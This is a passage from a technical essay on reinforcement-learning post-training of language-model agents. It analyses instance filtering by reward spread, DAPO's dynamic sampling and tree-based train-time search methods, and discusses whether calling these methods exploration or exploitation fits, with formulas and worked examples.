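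The signal-to-noise account doesn't explain why the agent trained on the half of the tasks with the narrowest spread reached 29%, while the agent trained on all the tasks reached 17%. If tasks with little spread contribute mostly noise, removing the informative half should have made the agent worse. Differences between runs may explain the result, since each figure is a peak and appears to come from one run. Alternatively, smaller updates may help whichever tasks they come from.

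### When luck creates the spread

High spread doesn't guarantee a useful signal, because returns can also vary by chance. Suppose a FrozenLake map is so slippery that even an optimal agent crosses it only half the time. That agent's returns still have a spread of 0.5, so the filter ranks the map first at every step, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it.

Wang and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of a task's gradient:

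$$\text{SNR}(x)\le\sqrt{L}\;\frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here L is the number of rollouts and σ(x) is the part of the spread that comes from randomness in the reward for the same behaviour. A low variance keeps the ratio low, but a high variance doesn't guarantee a high ratio. In a deterministic game such as Sokoban, the same behaviour always earns the same reward, so σ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the ratio. Filtering there has to be justified by regularization or GRPO's normalization.

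In a test of how chance affects the filter, the randomness of FrozenLake ranged from 0% to 100%. The filter gave a clear advantage up to 50%, but the advantage disappeared between 80% and 100%. In the original *RAGEN* version of the game, a third of moves go as intended, which corresponds to about 67% on this scale and falls between those two ranges.

### Does the filter change the mix of tasks?

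A filter that drops some tasks might help by shifting training towards an easier or more useful mix. Wang and colleagues tested this with a filter that kept all eight Sokoban tasks but used only half the rollouts for each, those with the highest and lowest rewards. This widens the spread of rewards within each task without changing the mix of tasks.

The agent trained this way reached 16.8%, compared with 12.9% without filtering and 23.6% with the task filter. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit doesn't come from a biased mix of tasks. But the 3.9-point gain could be due to chance, and other unfiltered runs reached 15.6% and 17%. The mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20, while the task filter raised it to 1.80. Most of the benefit appeared only when the filter could change which tasks contributed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new mix was part of the benefit.

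Filtering does change the mix of tasks. Wang and colleagues note that the filtered gradient is generally a biased estimate of the average over all sampled tasks. With the filter on, a trainer who wants the best average performance over the whole pool is instead following the gradient for the tasks whose results currently vary most.

### The objection that filtering narrows the batch

This filter cuts 16 tasks down to four, which is a problem if the goal is diversity. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive filtering "may narrow exploration coverage". How much the filter narrows the batch depends on which tasks it drops. If all rollouts get the same reward on each of 12 tasks, GRPO would have learned nothing from those rewards anyway, so four tasks contribute to the reward signal with or without the filter. If all 16 tasks have mixed results, the filter discards three quarters of the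 tasks GRPO could have learned from.

The remaining tasks may also be alike. Suppose a WebShop batch has eight requests for furniture, which the agent fulfils half the time, and eight for shoes, which it fulfils 5% of the time, with returns of 0 or 1. Ranking by return spread almost always fills all four places with furniture, so the update leaves out shoes even though they made up half the batch. Shoes are as likely to be chosen as furniture only once the success rate on furniture reaches 95%, because the spread is the same at 5% and 95%.

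Using fewer tasks can also make the update less accurate. Wang and colleagues show that the expected squared error of the filtered gradient around its own average is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i^2$$

where S is the set of n tasks kept and σᵢ² is the noise in the gradient for task i. They present this as a reason to filter, since dropping noisy tasks removes their terms from the sum. But the division by n² works in the opposite direction. If all 16 tasks are equally noisy, keeping four makes the error four times as large. Keeping four reduces it only if those four account for less than a sixteenth of the total noise.

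Djuhera and colleagues describe instance filtering as promoting task-level diversity, partly because their description includes the first step, in which the trainer samples different starting states. That step would supply the same variety without any ranking. They also cite the evidence from *RAGEN* that filtering prevents collapse. An agent that hasn't collapsed still produces different attempts and responds to the task in front of it, so filtering can preserve within-task diversity and input dependence over a long run, though it doesn't add tasks to an update.

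Filtering could still widen coverage over time. Once the agent masters one group of tasks, returns on those tasks vary less and the filter selects others instead. If the agent later forgets a mastered task, returns on it vary again and the filter can reselect it. This depends on the trainer still sampling every kind of task and the agent having some chance of success at each.

### Tasks that the agent never solves

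When returns are 0 or 1, a task that the agent never solves has zero spread in its returns, so a filter based on spread never selects it while other tasks have mixed results. The agent can start to solve it only if practice on other tasks carries over or a rare attempt succeeds by chance.

The filter may discard a rare success. At a success rate of 1%, only about 1% of groups of 16 attempts contain more than one success. A single success gives a spread of 0.24, which ranks below every task with between 2 and 14 successes. If four other tasks in the batch fall in that range, the filter discards the success, whereas an unfiltered GRPO update would have used it to make the successful behaviour more likely.

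Training on the selected tasks can also make the unsolved ones harder to solve. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared two language models before and after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. As the models concentrated on particular answers to the questions they had solved, they also gave fewer distinct answers to the questions they hadn't, which makes them less likely to reach a correct answer by chance.

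One remedy is to give rare successes more weight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) increases the advantage of correct answers on hard mathematics problems, but this has no effect when every sampled answer is wrong. Other methods change how the trainer uses the rollout budget, by making more attempts at hard tasks or searching for better attempts.

### DAPO's dynamic sampling

*DAPO* uses a more lenient rule, called dynamic sampling, that keeps the number of tasks constant. The trainer drops every problem that the model solved on all attempts or on none, then samples new problems until the batch is full. The table compares dynamic sampling with the two filters on the eight FrozenLake maps.

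| Successes in 16 attempts | Return spread | Top quarter | 90% of variance | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | keep | keep | keep |
| 11 | 0.46 | keep | keep | keep |
| 4 | 0.43 | drop | keep | keep |
| 14 | 0.33 | drop | keep | keep |
| 1 | 0.24 | drop | drop | keep |
| 0, 0 and 16 | 0 | drop | drop | replace |

Dynamic sampling keeps five of the original maps and adds three new ones with mixed results, so the update uses eight maps instead of two or four. It keeps the map with the single success. Dynamic sampling is also consistent with the evidence in *RAGEN-2* that all groups with mixed results are worth using.

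Discarding unanimous groups requires extra rollouts. If 44% of groups are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick estimate, the trainer has to try about 1.8 problems for each one it keeps. In *DAPO*'s own test, training still reached the same performance sooner with this filtering. The extra sampling need not slow training much when a few very long responses already determine how long each step takes.

In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, dynamic sampling held back accuracy after about step 75 and increased the compute needed for each step. The paper suggests that sampling may remove all the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones to compare. This can't happen under the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops all the responses to a problem together, so the cause remains unclear.

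Dynamic sampling also tends to remove very hard and very easy problems, which, according to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), biases training towards "a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems". The bias is weaker than with a filter that keeps only the widest spreads, since a hard problem stays in the batch whenever one attempt succeeds. But the replacements are disproportionately of medium difficulty, and the problems in a batch can all be different yet have similar difficulty or cover the same topic.

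### Selecting for coverage as well as difficulty

Choosing examples by difficulty can reduce the range of topics in the training data. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested selection by difficulty in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers. They used five measures of difficulty to select between 1% and 75% of the examples in three question-answering datasets, then trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the selected examples. Random selection often matched or outperformed the difficulty measures.

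To find out why, they grouped the examples into clusters by their embeddings and compared the share of each cluster in the full dataset, P, with its share in the selected subset, Q. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

which is zero when the subset has the same mix as the full data. In the WebShop example, furniture and shoes each make up half the sampled batch. If the trainer keeps only furniture, the divergence is 0.31 bits, and if it keeps two requests of each kind, the divergence is zero.

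Random subsets always had the lowest divergence, and subsets with higher divergence tended to produce less accurate models (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). Pandia and colleagues then selected one example from each cluster, ignoring difficulty. This method did about as well as random selection on the three datasets and better than every other method on small subsets of a more varied mixture, where a random sample is less likely to be balanced.

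These results support the concern about narrow batches, but they apply only partly to agents. The difficulty measures favour the hardest examples, while return spread favours tasks of intermediate difficulty. Pandia and colleagues also chose each subset only once, so any topic they left out stayed out for the rest of training. An instance filter chooses again at every step and can select different tasks as the agent improves.

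Most selection methods in reinforcement learning still focus on difficulty. According to *MaPP* (2026), the usual approach is to prioritize prompts of intermediate difficulty, because they are the most likely to produce mixed results. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring each prompt separately ignores how the prompts in a batch relate to each other. A batch of high-scoring prompts can therefore be repetitive.

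GPS builds the batch one prompt at a time, balancing intermediate difficulty against diversity and accounting for what the model being trained has already seen. Before any rollouts are generated for the batch, a separate small model uses the results of all earlier prompts to predict the success rate of every prompt in the pool, including those never tried. The trainer then generates rollouts only for the selected prompts, which avoids the main computational burden of both instance filtering and dynamic sampling.

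On mathematics and logic problems, training with GPS was up to twice as fast as with uniform sampling. GPS matched or beat methods that test prompts with real rollouts, while using up to 69% fewer rollouts. These gains come from prediction and diversity together, so they don't show how much covering a wider range of prompts contributed.

Selection can also affect diversity within tasks. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) selects problems by their estimated influence on performance, and the resulting models had much lower entropy than models trained on all the data. Models with lower entropy may discover fewer alternatives later.

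When the trainer knows what kinds of task the pool contains, a simpler protection is to rank tasks separately within each kind. In the WebShop example, the trainer would keep the two furniture requests and the two shoe requests with the widest spread. With a 5% success rate and 16 attempts per request, at least two of the eight shoe requests would have a success about 98% of the time. The update would then cover both kinds of product with the same number of rollouts, and the agent would start learning about shoes long before it had mastered furniture.

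## How search and task selection differ, and whether the labels fit

Train-time search and instance filtering both generate more data than the update uses and discard the rest. Search discards actions or attempts within a task, while instance filtering discards whole tasks.

| | Train-time search | Instance filtering |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainer chooses | Actions or attempts within each task | Tasks within each batch |
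| When | During the attempts (after them in best-of-N) | After all attempts, before the update |
| Signal | A high reward or progress score | A wide spread of returns |
| Main cost | More executed actions, and usually an environment that can go back | Rollouts that never reach the update |
| Failure it guards against | An early mistake that ruins the attempt | Updates on tasks with nearly identical returns |

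The two signals can conflict. When returns are 0 or 1, sixteen successes at one task are the best result a search can produce, but the filter ranks that task last.

Djuhera and colleagues describe search as exploitation and filtering as exploration. Taken literally, these labels can mislead, because search does not necessarily narrow what the agent tries and filtering does not necessarily widen it.

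### Is search exploitation?

A language agent that exploits in the bandit sense always takes the action it considers best. Beam search instead has the policy propose several actions and executes all of them, including some that a single rollout would probably miss.

Trying an unlikely action to see where it leads is exploration in the classical sense, and Djuhera and colleagues also use the word that way. In their illustration of best-of-4 on Sokoban, they label the step in which the agent tries different opening moves "Exploration" and the choice among the results "Selection".

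The best defence of their terminology is that it describes what the search keeps. They measure exploitation by the average reward of the training rollouts. On Sokoban, all three search methods gave a higher average than filtering alone. The policy proposes every candidate, so the search can only make the better part of the policy's existing behaviour more common. On this view, exploration is a step inside the search, and the policy learns from the selection that follows.

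Other researchers also build trees of attempts during training, but they use different rules to branch and prune, and most describe the purpose as exploration.

### Random branches in Tree-GRPO

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses trees to get more rollouts from the same budget. In its method, Tree-GRPO, the policy makes M complete attempts at a task, and each attempt becomes the trunk of a tree. In each of L rounds, the trainer picks N random steps in each tree, and the policy continues from each of those steps to a new ending. The final group contains M(LN + 1) rollouts.

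A branch starts halfway through an attempt on average, so it costs about half as much as a complete rollout. If a complete rollout costs B, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{tree}}]=M\,B+M\,L\,N\,\frac{B}{2}$$

Ji and colleagues' formula has no M in the second term. That is correct for one tree, but with several trees the term has to cover the branches in all of them.

A budget of four complete rollouts allows four independent attempts, six rollouts from two trees with two branches each, or seven from one tree with six branches. The second option matches the figure Ji and colleagues report, about 1.5 times as many rollouts for the same budget. Using one tree instead of two adds only one rollout, and all seven then come from a single original attempt. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer trees "narrows the exploration scope", because more rollouts share the same opening.

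The shared openings do help with assigning credit. Tree-GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage within its own tree and again across the whole group, then adds the two. Suppose one tree has returns 1, 1, 0 and another has 0, 0, 0. The failure in the first tree gets −1.41 within the tree and −0.71 across the group, for a total of −2.12. Each failure in the second tree gets only −0.71. The update therefore penalizes most strongly the branch that failed where its siblings succeeded.

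Tree-GRPO branches at random and keeps every rollout, so it favours neither high returns nor new behaviour. Whether building a tree counts as exploration or exploitation therefore depends on how the trainer decides where to branch and which rollouts to keep.

### Branching where the agent is unsure

In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) branch rollouts where the policy is uncertain. They found that the entropy of agents using a search engine or a Python interpreter rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool returns its result. Search results caused a larger rise than Python output, probably because a page of text allows more possible continuations than a number does.

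Their method, ARPO, starts with some complete attempts and reserves the rest of the rollout budget for these uncertain moments. After each tool call, the agent writes a few tokens, and the trainer compares their entropy with the entropy at the start of the attempt. The trainer adds branches at that point if

$$\alpha+\beta\,\Delta H_t>\tau$$

where ΔH is the normalised change in entropy and the other three symbols are constants. With α = 0.3, β = 1 and τ = 0.5, for example, a rise of 0.3 would trigger branching and a rise of 0.1 would not. If the attempts end before the reserve runs out, the trainer spends the remainder on new complete attempts.

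Dong and colleagues want the agent to try a wider range of ways to use its tools, which is exploration in the ordinary sense. Their branching rule does not depend on whether an attempt is going well. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a narrower version that branches only at the tool call, and only when every attempt that used a tool has failed.

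### Pruning near-duplicates

LATR (Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts) prunes its tree to increase variety. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* for mathematics and logic problems that a model answers in one turn. They observed that small differences in sampling often have no lasting effect. For example, a model that writes "calculate" instead of "compute" usually goes on to reason in the same way.

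LATR creates a branch when a second token is nearly as probable as the first choice. Both versions continue for a fixed number of tokens. The trainer then counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one continuation into the other, and divides by the length to get a distance. Two 20-token continuations that differ by three substitutions have a distance of 0.15. The trainer removes the new branch if the distance is below a threshold, whether or not that branch would have led to a correct answer.

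After training with LATR under GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 28.4% of held-out mathematics problems in one attempt, compared with 24.1% after training with ordinary sampling. The share it solved at least once in eight attempts hardly changed, at 51.9% compared with 51.3%. LATR was designed for exploration, but here it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. On the arithmetic game Countdown, the one-attempt rate rose by 5.0 points and the eight-attempt rate by 3.5.

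LATR can also move the training data too far from the policy's normal behaviour, as very wide beams do in TSR. Xing and colleagues worried that a model trained only on deliberately varied responses would explore too much when deployed, where it usually gives a single answer. They therefore generate fewer rollouts with LATR and more with ordinary sampling as training goes on.

### More continuations for promising attempts

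PATR, the method that stops weak attempts early but keeps them as negative examples, also gives extra continuations to strong ones. Li and colleagues start with four attempts per task and, every few turns, score those still running. The two with the highest scores each split into two continuations, and most of the others continue as before. The trainer stops an attempt if its score falls far below the median or if it repeats the same action six times.

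Li and colleagues describe this as a way to explore more effectively. But the scores measure progress, and on FrozenLake they depend on the distance to the goal, much like the scores in TSR. The researchers behind TSR call their approach exploitation, though both groups use nearly the same signal to decide which attempts get more of the budget.

To see how much the score contributed, Li and colleagues also built the same kind of trees with random branching. On FrozenLake, a model with 0.5 billion parameters reached 75.8% with PATR but only 56.3% with random branching, which was worse than the 66.5% it reached with ordinary GRPO, which uses no trees. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap between random and score-guided branching was much smaller, at 72.7% against 74.3%. On real software issues, random branching reached 24.8% and the better of two scorers reached 27.2%, a difference within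 sampling error.

The following table compares the five methods.

| Method | Where it branches | What it drops before the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-GRPO | At random steps | Nothing |
| ARPO | Where entropy rises after a tool call | Nothing |
| LATR | At tokens with a close alternative | Near-duplicates |
| PATR | At high-scoring partial attempts | Nothing |
| TSR with beam search | At every turn | Low-scoring partial attempts |

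Only TSR drops attempts from the training data because they score badly. Djuhera and colleagues distinguish their method from the others in the same way, and this is a good reason to associate TSR with exploitation. But the reason applies only to the pruning, since the search also has to try the actions that it later prunes.

### TSR against ARPO

Djuhera and colleagues compared TSR's beam search with ARPO on WebShop, using the same 3-billion-parameter model, optimizer and rollout budget. Both methods also received the same signal, so better information is less likely to explain the result.

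| Signal | ARPO (%) | TSR with beam search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 75.2 ± 1.5 | 78.6 ± 1.4 |
| Progress score | 80.4 ± 1.3 | 85.3 ± 1.1 |

Both methods use entropy, but ARPO adds branches where the policy is least certain, while TSR keeps the candidates the policy is most confident about. With entropy as the signal, TSR outperformed ARPO by 3.4 points, a little over twice the variation between runs. With the progress score, its lead was 4.9 points, about four times that variation. The signal mattered more than the method, since switching from entropy to the progress score added 5.2 points to ARPO and 6.7 to TSR.

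These results come from TSR's developers, who wrote their own version of ARPO and had to adapt it. The original branches after tool calls, but theirs branches at the quarter of steps with the highest entropy and tries four actions at each. They tuned it with about as many trial runs as they gave TSR. To use the progress score, they also added a step, absent from the original, that decides which branches to keep when the budget can't cover all of them. The 80.4% is therefore the result for a hybrid, which differs from the method Dong and colleagues proposed.

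The comparison does not isolate exploitation from exploration either, because the methods also differ in how often they branch and in how they assign advantages to shared openings. Li and colleagues, who were evaluating their own method, PATR, likewise found that branching by progress did better than ARPO. PATR led by about six points on FrozenLake with both models, but by only 1.8 points on software issues, which is too small to rule out chance. The two sets of results suggest that branching by a good progress score works better than branching by uncertainty in these environments, at least for small models.

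### Is filtering exploration?

Suppose each task is an arm of a slot machine, and its payout is how much the agent learns from it. The instance filter estimates each task's payout from the spread of its returns and keeps the tasks with the highest estimates, which is exploitation in the bandit sense.

A rule designed for exploration would sometimes choose a task because the trainer knows little about it. In bandit problems, the upper-confidence-bound rule does this by adding a bonus to each arm's average payout:

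$$\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where t is the total number of pulls so far and $n_i$ is the number of pulls of arm i. Suppose one arm has averaged 0.4 over 100 pulls and another 0.2 over four pulls. Their scores are 0.70 and 1.72, so the player tries the less familiar arm, even though its record is worse. The instance filter has no such bonus. It ranks only the tasks in the current batch and keeps no count of how often the trainer has used each one.

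The label is also questionable because the filter ranks tasks only after the agent has attempted them. The ranking therefore can't reveal anything new, and any discovery comes from the initial random draw of tasks.

One argument for the label is that the filter selects tasks with uncertain outcomes, as active learning does. It shifts training towards tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, whereas selecting only for high reward would favour tasks that the agent already solves.

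But a task with an uncertain outcome can still be familiar. Eight successes in 16 attempts give an estimated success rate of 50%, with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The filter has no such estimate for a task the trainer has never drawn, so it can't rank that task. "Exploration" therefore fits the drawing of new tasks, which Djuhera and colleagues count as part of instance filtering, better than it fits the ranking.

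### Definitions based on what the agent knows

The dispute arises partly because the labels "exploration" and "exploitation" refer to procedures. We can instead define them by their results, so that the same test applies to any method. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that search mazes and grids of rooms for valuable balls over several episodes. The agents remember earlier episodes, but their parameters don't change.

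After each episode, a program calculates the highest return available to someone who knows only what the agent has seen. Call this $R^{\sigma}$, the agent's actual return $R$, and the highest return possible with full knowledge $R^*$. The total shortfall then has two parts:

$$R^*-R=\underbrace{(R^*-R^{\sigma})}_{\text{exploration gap}}+\underbrace{(R^{\sigma}-R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}$$

The exploration gap is the return an agent loses because of what it hasn't discovered, and the exploitation gap is the return it loses by not using what it knows. In an example from Grams and colleagues, the highest possible return is 15. An agent first earns 9, the most it could earn with what it knows, so its exploration gap is 6 and its exploitation gap is zero. In the next episode, it takes an unfamiliar path and earns only 3, but learns enough to earn 12 in future. The exploration gap falls to 3,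 while the exploitation gap rises to 9. Return alone would suggest that the agent got worse, even though it had learned something useful.

Under this definition, search during training can be either exploration or exploitation. Beam search narrows the exploration gap when it finds the first solution to a puzzle that the agent has never solved, but it only helps the agent use what it knows when it finds more copies of a solution that the agent already finds half the time. Instance filtering leaves the gap unchanged at the moment of filtering because it adds no observations. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to write a program that makes the best possible use of the agent's knowledge, which is impractical in many realistic environments.

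### Counting errors in the agent's actions

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, avoid needing an optimal player by looking for actions that no sensible strategy would include. Their agents move around a grid that is mostly hidden at first, and must find a set of subtasks and complete them in an order they also have to discover.

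Whether a move is an error depends on what the agent could usefully do next. The agent has to explore if no known subtask is ready to complete. It has to exploit if the final goal is ready, or if a subtask is ready and no unseen cells remain within reach. Otherwise, it may do either. A move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any useful cell. The error counts against the required activity, or against both if either was acceptable.

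That rule alone would miss an agent that wanders between useful cells without reaching any of them, so Park and colleagues also penalise repetition. One part of the penalty counts loops by taking the number of distinct connections the agent has used since it last made progress, subtracting the number of cells visited, and adding one. An agent that walks through four cells in a row has used three connections, which gives 3 − 4 + 1 = 0. If it then steps from the fourth cell to the first, it closes a loop and the count rises to 1. When the agent has more than one useful cell to head for, a move that closes a loop is an error.

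Exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rate across 13 language models, and exploitation error for less than 1%. The task's design partly explains this, since an agent can't finish without first finding the necessary subtasks. The result doesn't imply that exploration matters more in training, or that task selection matters more than search.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues is more directly relevant to the labels. When they told GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration, its exploration error fell from 0.123 to 0.099, and its exploitation error also fell, from 0.143 to 0.130. Telling it to prioritise exploitation lowered the exploitation error to 0.129 but raised the exploration error to 0.152. An agent can therefore improve at both at once, although some errors count towards both measures, which makes them more likely to move together.

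In other settings, simpler counts can measure exploration and exploitation. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave language models a fixed budget of simulated, noisy laboratory tests to spend on new candidates or on re-testing promising ones. A trainer faces a similar choice between new tasks and further attempts at the same task. Three of the five models spent most of their budget on re-testing, and one made the opposite mistake in one of the simulated settings by trusting single readings. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a game about finding the highest point on a curve, where models often settled early on a local peak and spent most of their remaining guesses nearby.

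*Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much trained agents explore when they have no task. Each agent enters an environment, and the researchers record what share of a fixed list of locations, objects and important states it discovers. Training with GRPO on ordinary tasks reduced this share from 28.5% to 18.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model. An agent can therefore become less inclined to explore while it trains for success, even if its training data cover many tasks. Researchers could easily run the same test on agents trained with and without search, and with and without filtering. Whatever the procedures are called, the results would show which one preserves exploration.

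## Combining search with instance filtering

TSR searches for good attempts before filtering tasks, so the filter ranks tasks by returns that the search has already changed. A task that would rank first under plain sampling can rank last after a search. The number of tasks that contribute to an update can also fall while the attempts improve.

### One step of the combined algorithm

Djuhera and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1 in their paper. With best-of-N as the search and the settings from their main experiments, one training step goes like this:

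1. The trainer samples 16 task instances.
2. The agent makes 32 attempts at each task, and the trainer keeps the 16 with the highest returns.
3. The trainer calculates each task's return spread from the 16 attempts it kept.
4. The trainer ranks the tasks by spread and keeps the top four.
5. PPO or GRPO updates the policy on the 64 attempts that belong to those four tasks.

The agent makes 512 attempts in this step and learns from 64 of them. The ratio is the same for beam search, which executes up to 2,560 actions in a five-turn game and uses at most 320 of them in the update. Three quarters of the search effort goes into tasks that the filter then drops.

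GRPO also calculates advantages from the attempts that remain after the search. If the agent solves a task with returns of 0 or 1 a quarter of the time, 4 of 16 attempts succeed in a typical plain group, and each success has an advantage of +1.73. After the search, 8 of the 16 succeed, and each success has an advantage of only +1. Each failure's advantage goes from −0.58 to −1, so the update penalises each remaining failure more strongly.

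Djuhera and colleagues describe the spread after search as the uncertainty that remains once the attempts have improved, but they did not separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the search.

### A shift towards harder tasks

A simple calculation shows how strong the interaction could be. It is an illustration, not a result from the TSR experiments. Suppose returns are 0 or 1 and the agent solves a task with probability p. Its 32 attempts then contain 32p successes on average, and the best 16 include all of them, up to the limit of 16. The success rate among the attempts kept is therefore

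$$q=\min(1,\,2p)$$

and their return spread is √(q(1−q)).

| Success rate per attempt | Spread in 16 plain attempts | Successes in the best 16 of 32 | Spread in the best 16 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0.30 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 16 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.43 | 16 | 0 |

Without search, the filter ranks tasks highest when the agent solves them half the time. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) reports that GRPO's gradient is largest at this same success rate. After the search, the top rank goes to tasks that the agent solves a quarter of the time, and the 50% task falls from first place to joint last.

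The table uses expected numbers, which ignore random variation. At a success rate of 50%, 32 attempts include at least 16 successes 57% of the time. In the other 43% of cases, some failures are kept, so the average spread is about 0.15 instead of zero. The task with a 25% success rate averages about 0.47, so it still ranks well ahead.

The shift helps with tasks that the agent rarely solves. At a success rate of 5%, a plain group of 16 contains a success 56% of the time, but the best 16 of 32 contain one 81% of the time. However, the agent gets little further practice on a task once it succeeds more than half the time, even though a layout it solves only 75% of the time still needs work.

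Results from mathematics suggest that this practice matters. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) compared a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on problems of intermediate difficulty with one trained on random problems. Of the 500 test problems, the first model learned to solve 21.3 problems that the untrained model had sometimes failed, succeeding on all 16 attempts, compared with 16.4 for the second. The untrained model had already solved most of these problems in 12 to 15 of 16 attempts. If an agent's tasks were like these, keeping the best 16 of 32 attempts would remove almost every failure, and the filter would drop the tasks before the agent became reliable.

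With 0-or-1 returns, best-of-N is also similar to task selection. In Bay and Yearick's earlier formula, a task's contribution to the gradient is the difference between its average success and its average failure, multiplied by the return spread. Best-of-N picks attempts by return alone, so the successes and failures it keeps are typical of the task. The expected difference between them stays the same, and only the multiplier changes. Leaving aside clipping and noise, best-of-N therefore changes how much each task counts, but not what the agent learns from it. This may be one reason best-of-N gained so much less than beam search on FrozenLake.

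### Better attempts from fewer useful tasks

Now take a whole batch under the same assumptions. The agent solves eight of the 16 tasks 90% of the time, four of them 30% of the time, and the last four never. With plain sampling, the mean return is

$$\frac{8\times0.9+4\times0.3+4\times0}{16}\approx0.53.$$

About 6.5 of the easy tasks and all four of the 30% tasks have mixed outcomes, so about 10.5 tasks provide a training signal under GRPO.

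If the trainer keeps the best 16 of 32 attempts at each task, all the kept attempts at the easy tasks succeed. On tasks with a 30% success rate, the rate rises to 60%, and on the impossible tasks it stays at zero. The mean return rises to 0.65, but the number of tasks with mixed outcomes falls to about four. The average training reward, which Djuhera and colleagues use to measure exploitation, would reflect the higher return but not the drop in tasks with mixed outcomes.

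Under a strict filter that keeps four tasks, this loss would usually matter little, because the filter would usually keep the four 30% tasks with or without search. The loss would matter more under a lenient filter, which could otherwise have used all 10.5 tasks, and lenient filters did best on Sokoban in *RAGEN-2*. It would also matter under the strict filter if the batch contained only three tasks of medium difficulty, because the fourth place would then go to a task with identical returns and GRPO would learn from only three tasks.

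Generating 32 attempts and keeping 16 does not have to reduce the number of useful tasks. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to choose which answers to train on. They had a 3-billion-parameter model write 64 answers to each school mathematics problem, then trained it on the 16 with the highest rewards, the 16 with the greatest variance in reward, 16 spaced evenly across the range of rewards, or 16 chosen at random. The set with the greatest variance gave the best test accuracy throughout training. They warn that keeping only the answers with the highest rewards removes negative feedback and can make the model considerably worse.

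They prove that with 0-or-1 rewards, taking half the set from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom maximizes variance. In the example batch, this rule would keep eight successes and eight failures on a typical 30% task, and every available failure on the easy tasks. The mean return would stay at about 0.53, but the number of tasks with mixed outcomes would rise to 11.7. The same 32 attempts per task can produce either better training data or a larger number of informative tasks, depending on which 16 the trainer keeps.

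In TSR's experiments, keeping the best attempts did no visible harm, and best-of-N did slightly better than filtering alone. But they did not test a greatest-variance rule, so they can't show whether such a rule would have done better. The mathematics experiment can't show this for agents either, because it had no task filter and no multi-turn tasks.

### Why beam search may behave differently

The figures above apply to best-of-N, which ranks all 32 attempts at a task together and can fill the group with successes. Beam search builds a group of 16 by taking two attempts from each of eight separate trees, so a tree that finds no solution still contributes two failures. If each tree succeeds half the time and its two attempts always have the same outcome, fewer than 1% of groups are unanimous (all successes or all failures). Best-of-N produces a unanimous group 57% of the time on a task with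 a 50% success rate.

Pairing can also make it more likely that all attempts in a group have the same outcome. At a success rate of 90%, this happens in about 19% of groups of 16 independent attempts. If the two attempts in each pair always have the same outcome, the group has only eight independent results, and the figure rises to 43%.

The filter favors tasks where half of the attempts succeed after search. If beam search raises the success rate on some tasks from 35% to 50%, the filter will favor those that plain attempts solve 35% of the time, a smaller shift than under best-of-N. Measuring the actual shift would require success rates for plain and searched attempts on the same tasks at several points in training. On FrozenLake and WebShop, beam search also ranks attempts by a progress score, so it may keep a failed attempt that came close to the goal.

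Very wide beams bring back some of the pooling. At a width of 30, a single tree produces 30 finished attempts, and the trainer keeps the top 16. This selection might remove failures much as best-of-N does. Along with the previously discussed drift away from the policy, that could help explain why wide beams perform poorly.

Graded rewards also change the figures. In Sokoban, longer solutions earn slightly less. The difference is too small to change the filter's ranking much, but it would make best-of-N favour shorter solutions among the successes, so the agent could also learn to solve puzzles in fewer moves.

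Partial credit can distort how tasks are ranked. Suppose that 32 attempts at a WebShop request include eight perfect purchases worth 1, eight near misses worth 0.75, and 16 failures worth 0. If only perfect purchases counted, the best 16 attempts would have a spread of 0.5, and the request would rank near the top. With partial credit, the best 16 are the perfect purchases and the near misses, which have a spread of only 0.125. The filter would probably drop the request, although the agent gets it exactly right only a quarter of the time.

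### Choosing tasks before the search

A trainer could choose tasks before searching, to avoid searching on those the filter will drop. Koyluoglu's method selects mathematics problems before training on them, though it doesn't use search. Before training begins, the model answers every problem in the pool eight times, and the trainer sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each bin, the trainer keeps an estimate of the current return spread and how uncertain that estimate is. To choose a problem, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and picks a random problem from the bin with the highest value. It then uses the results to update that bin's estimate.

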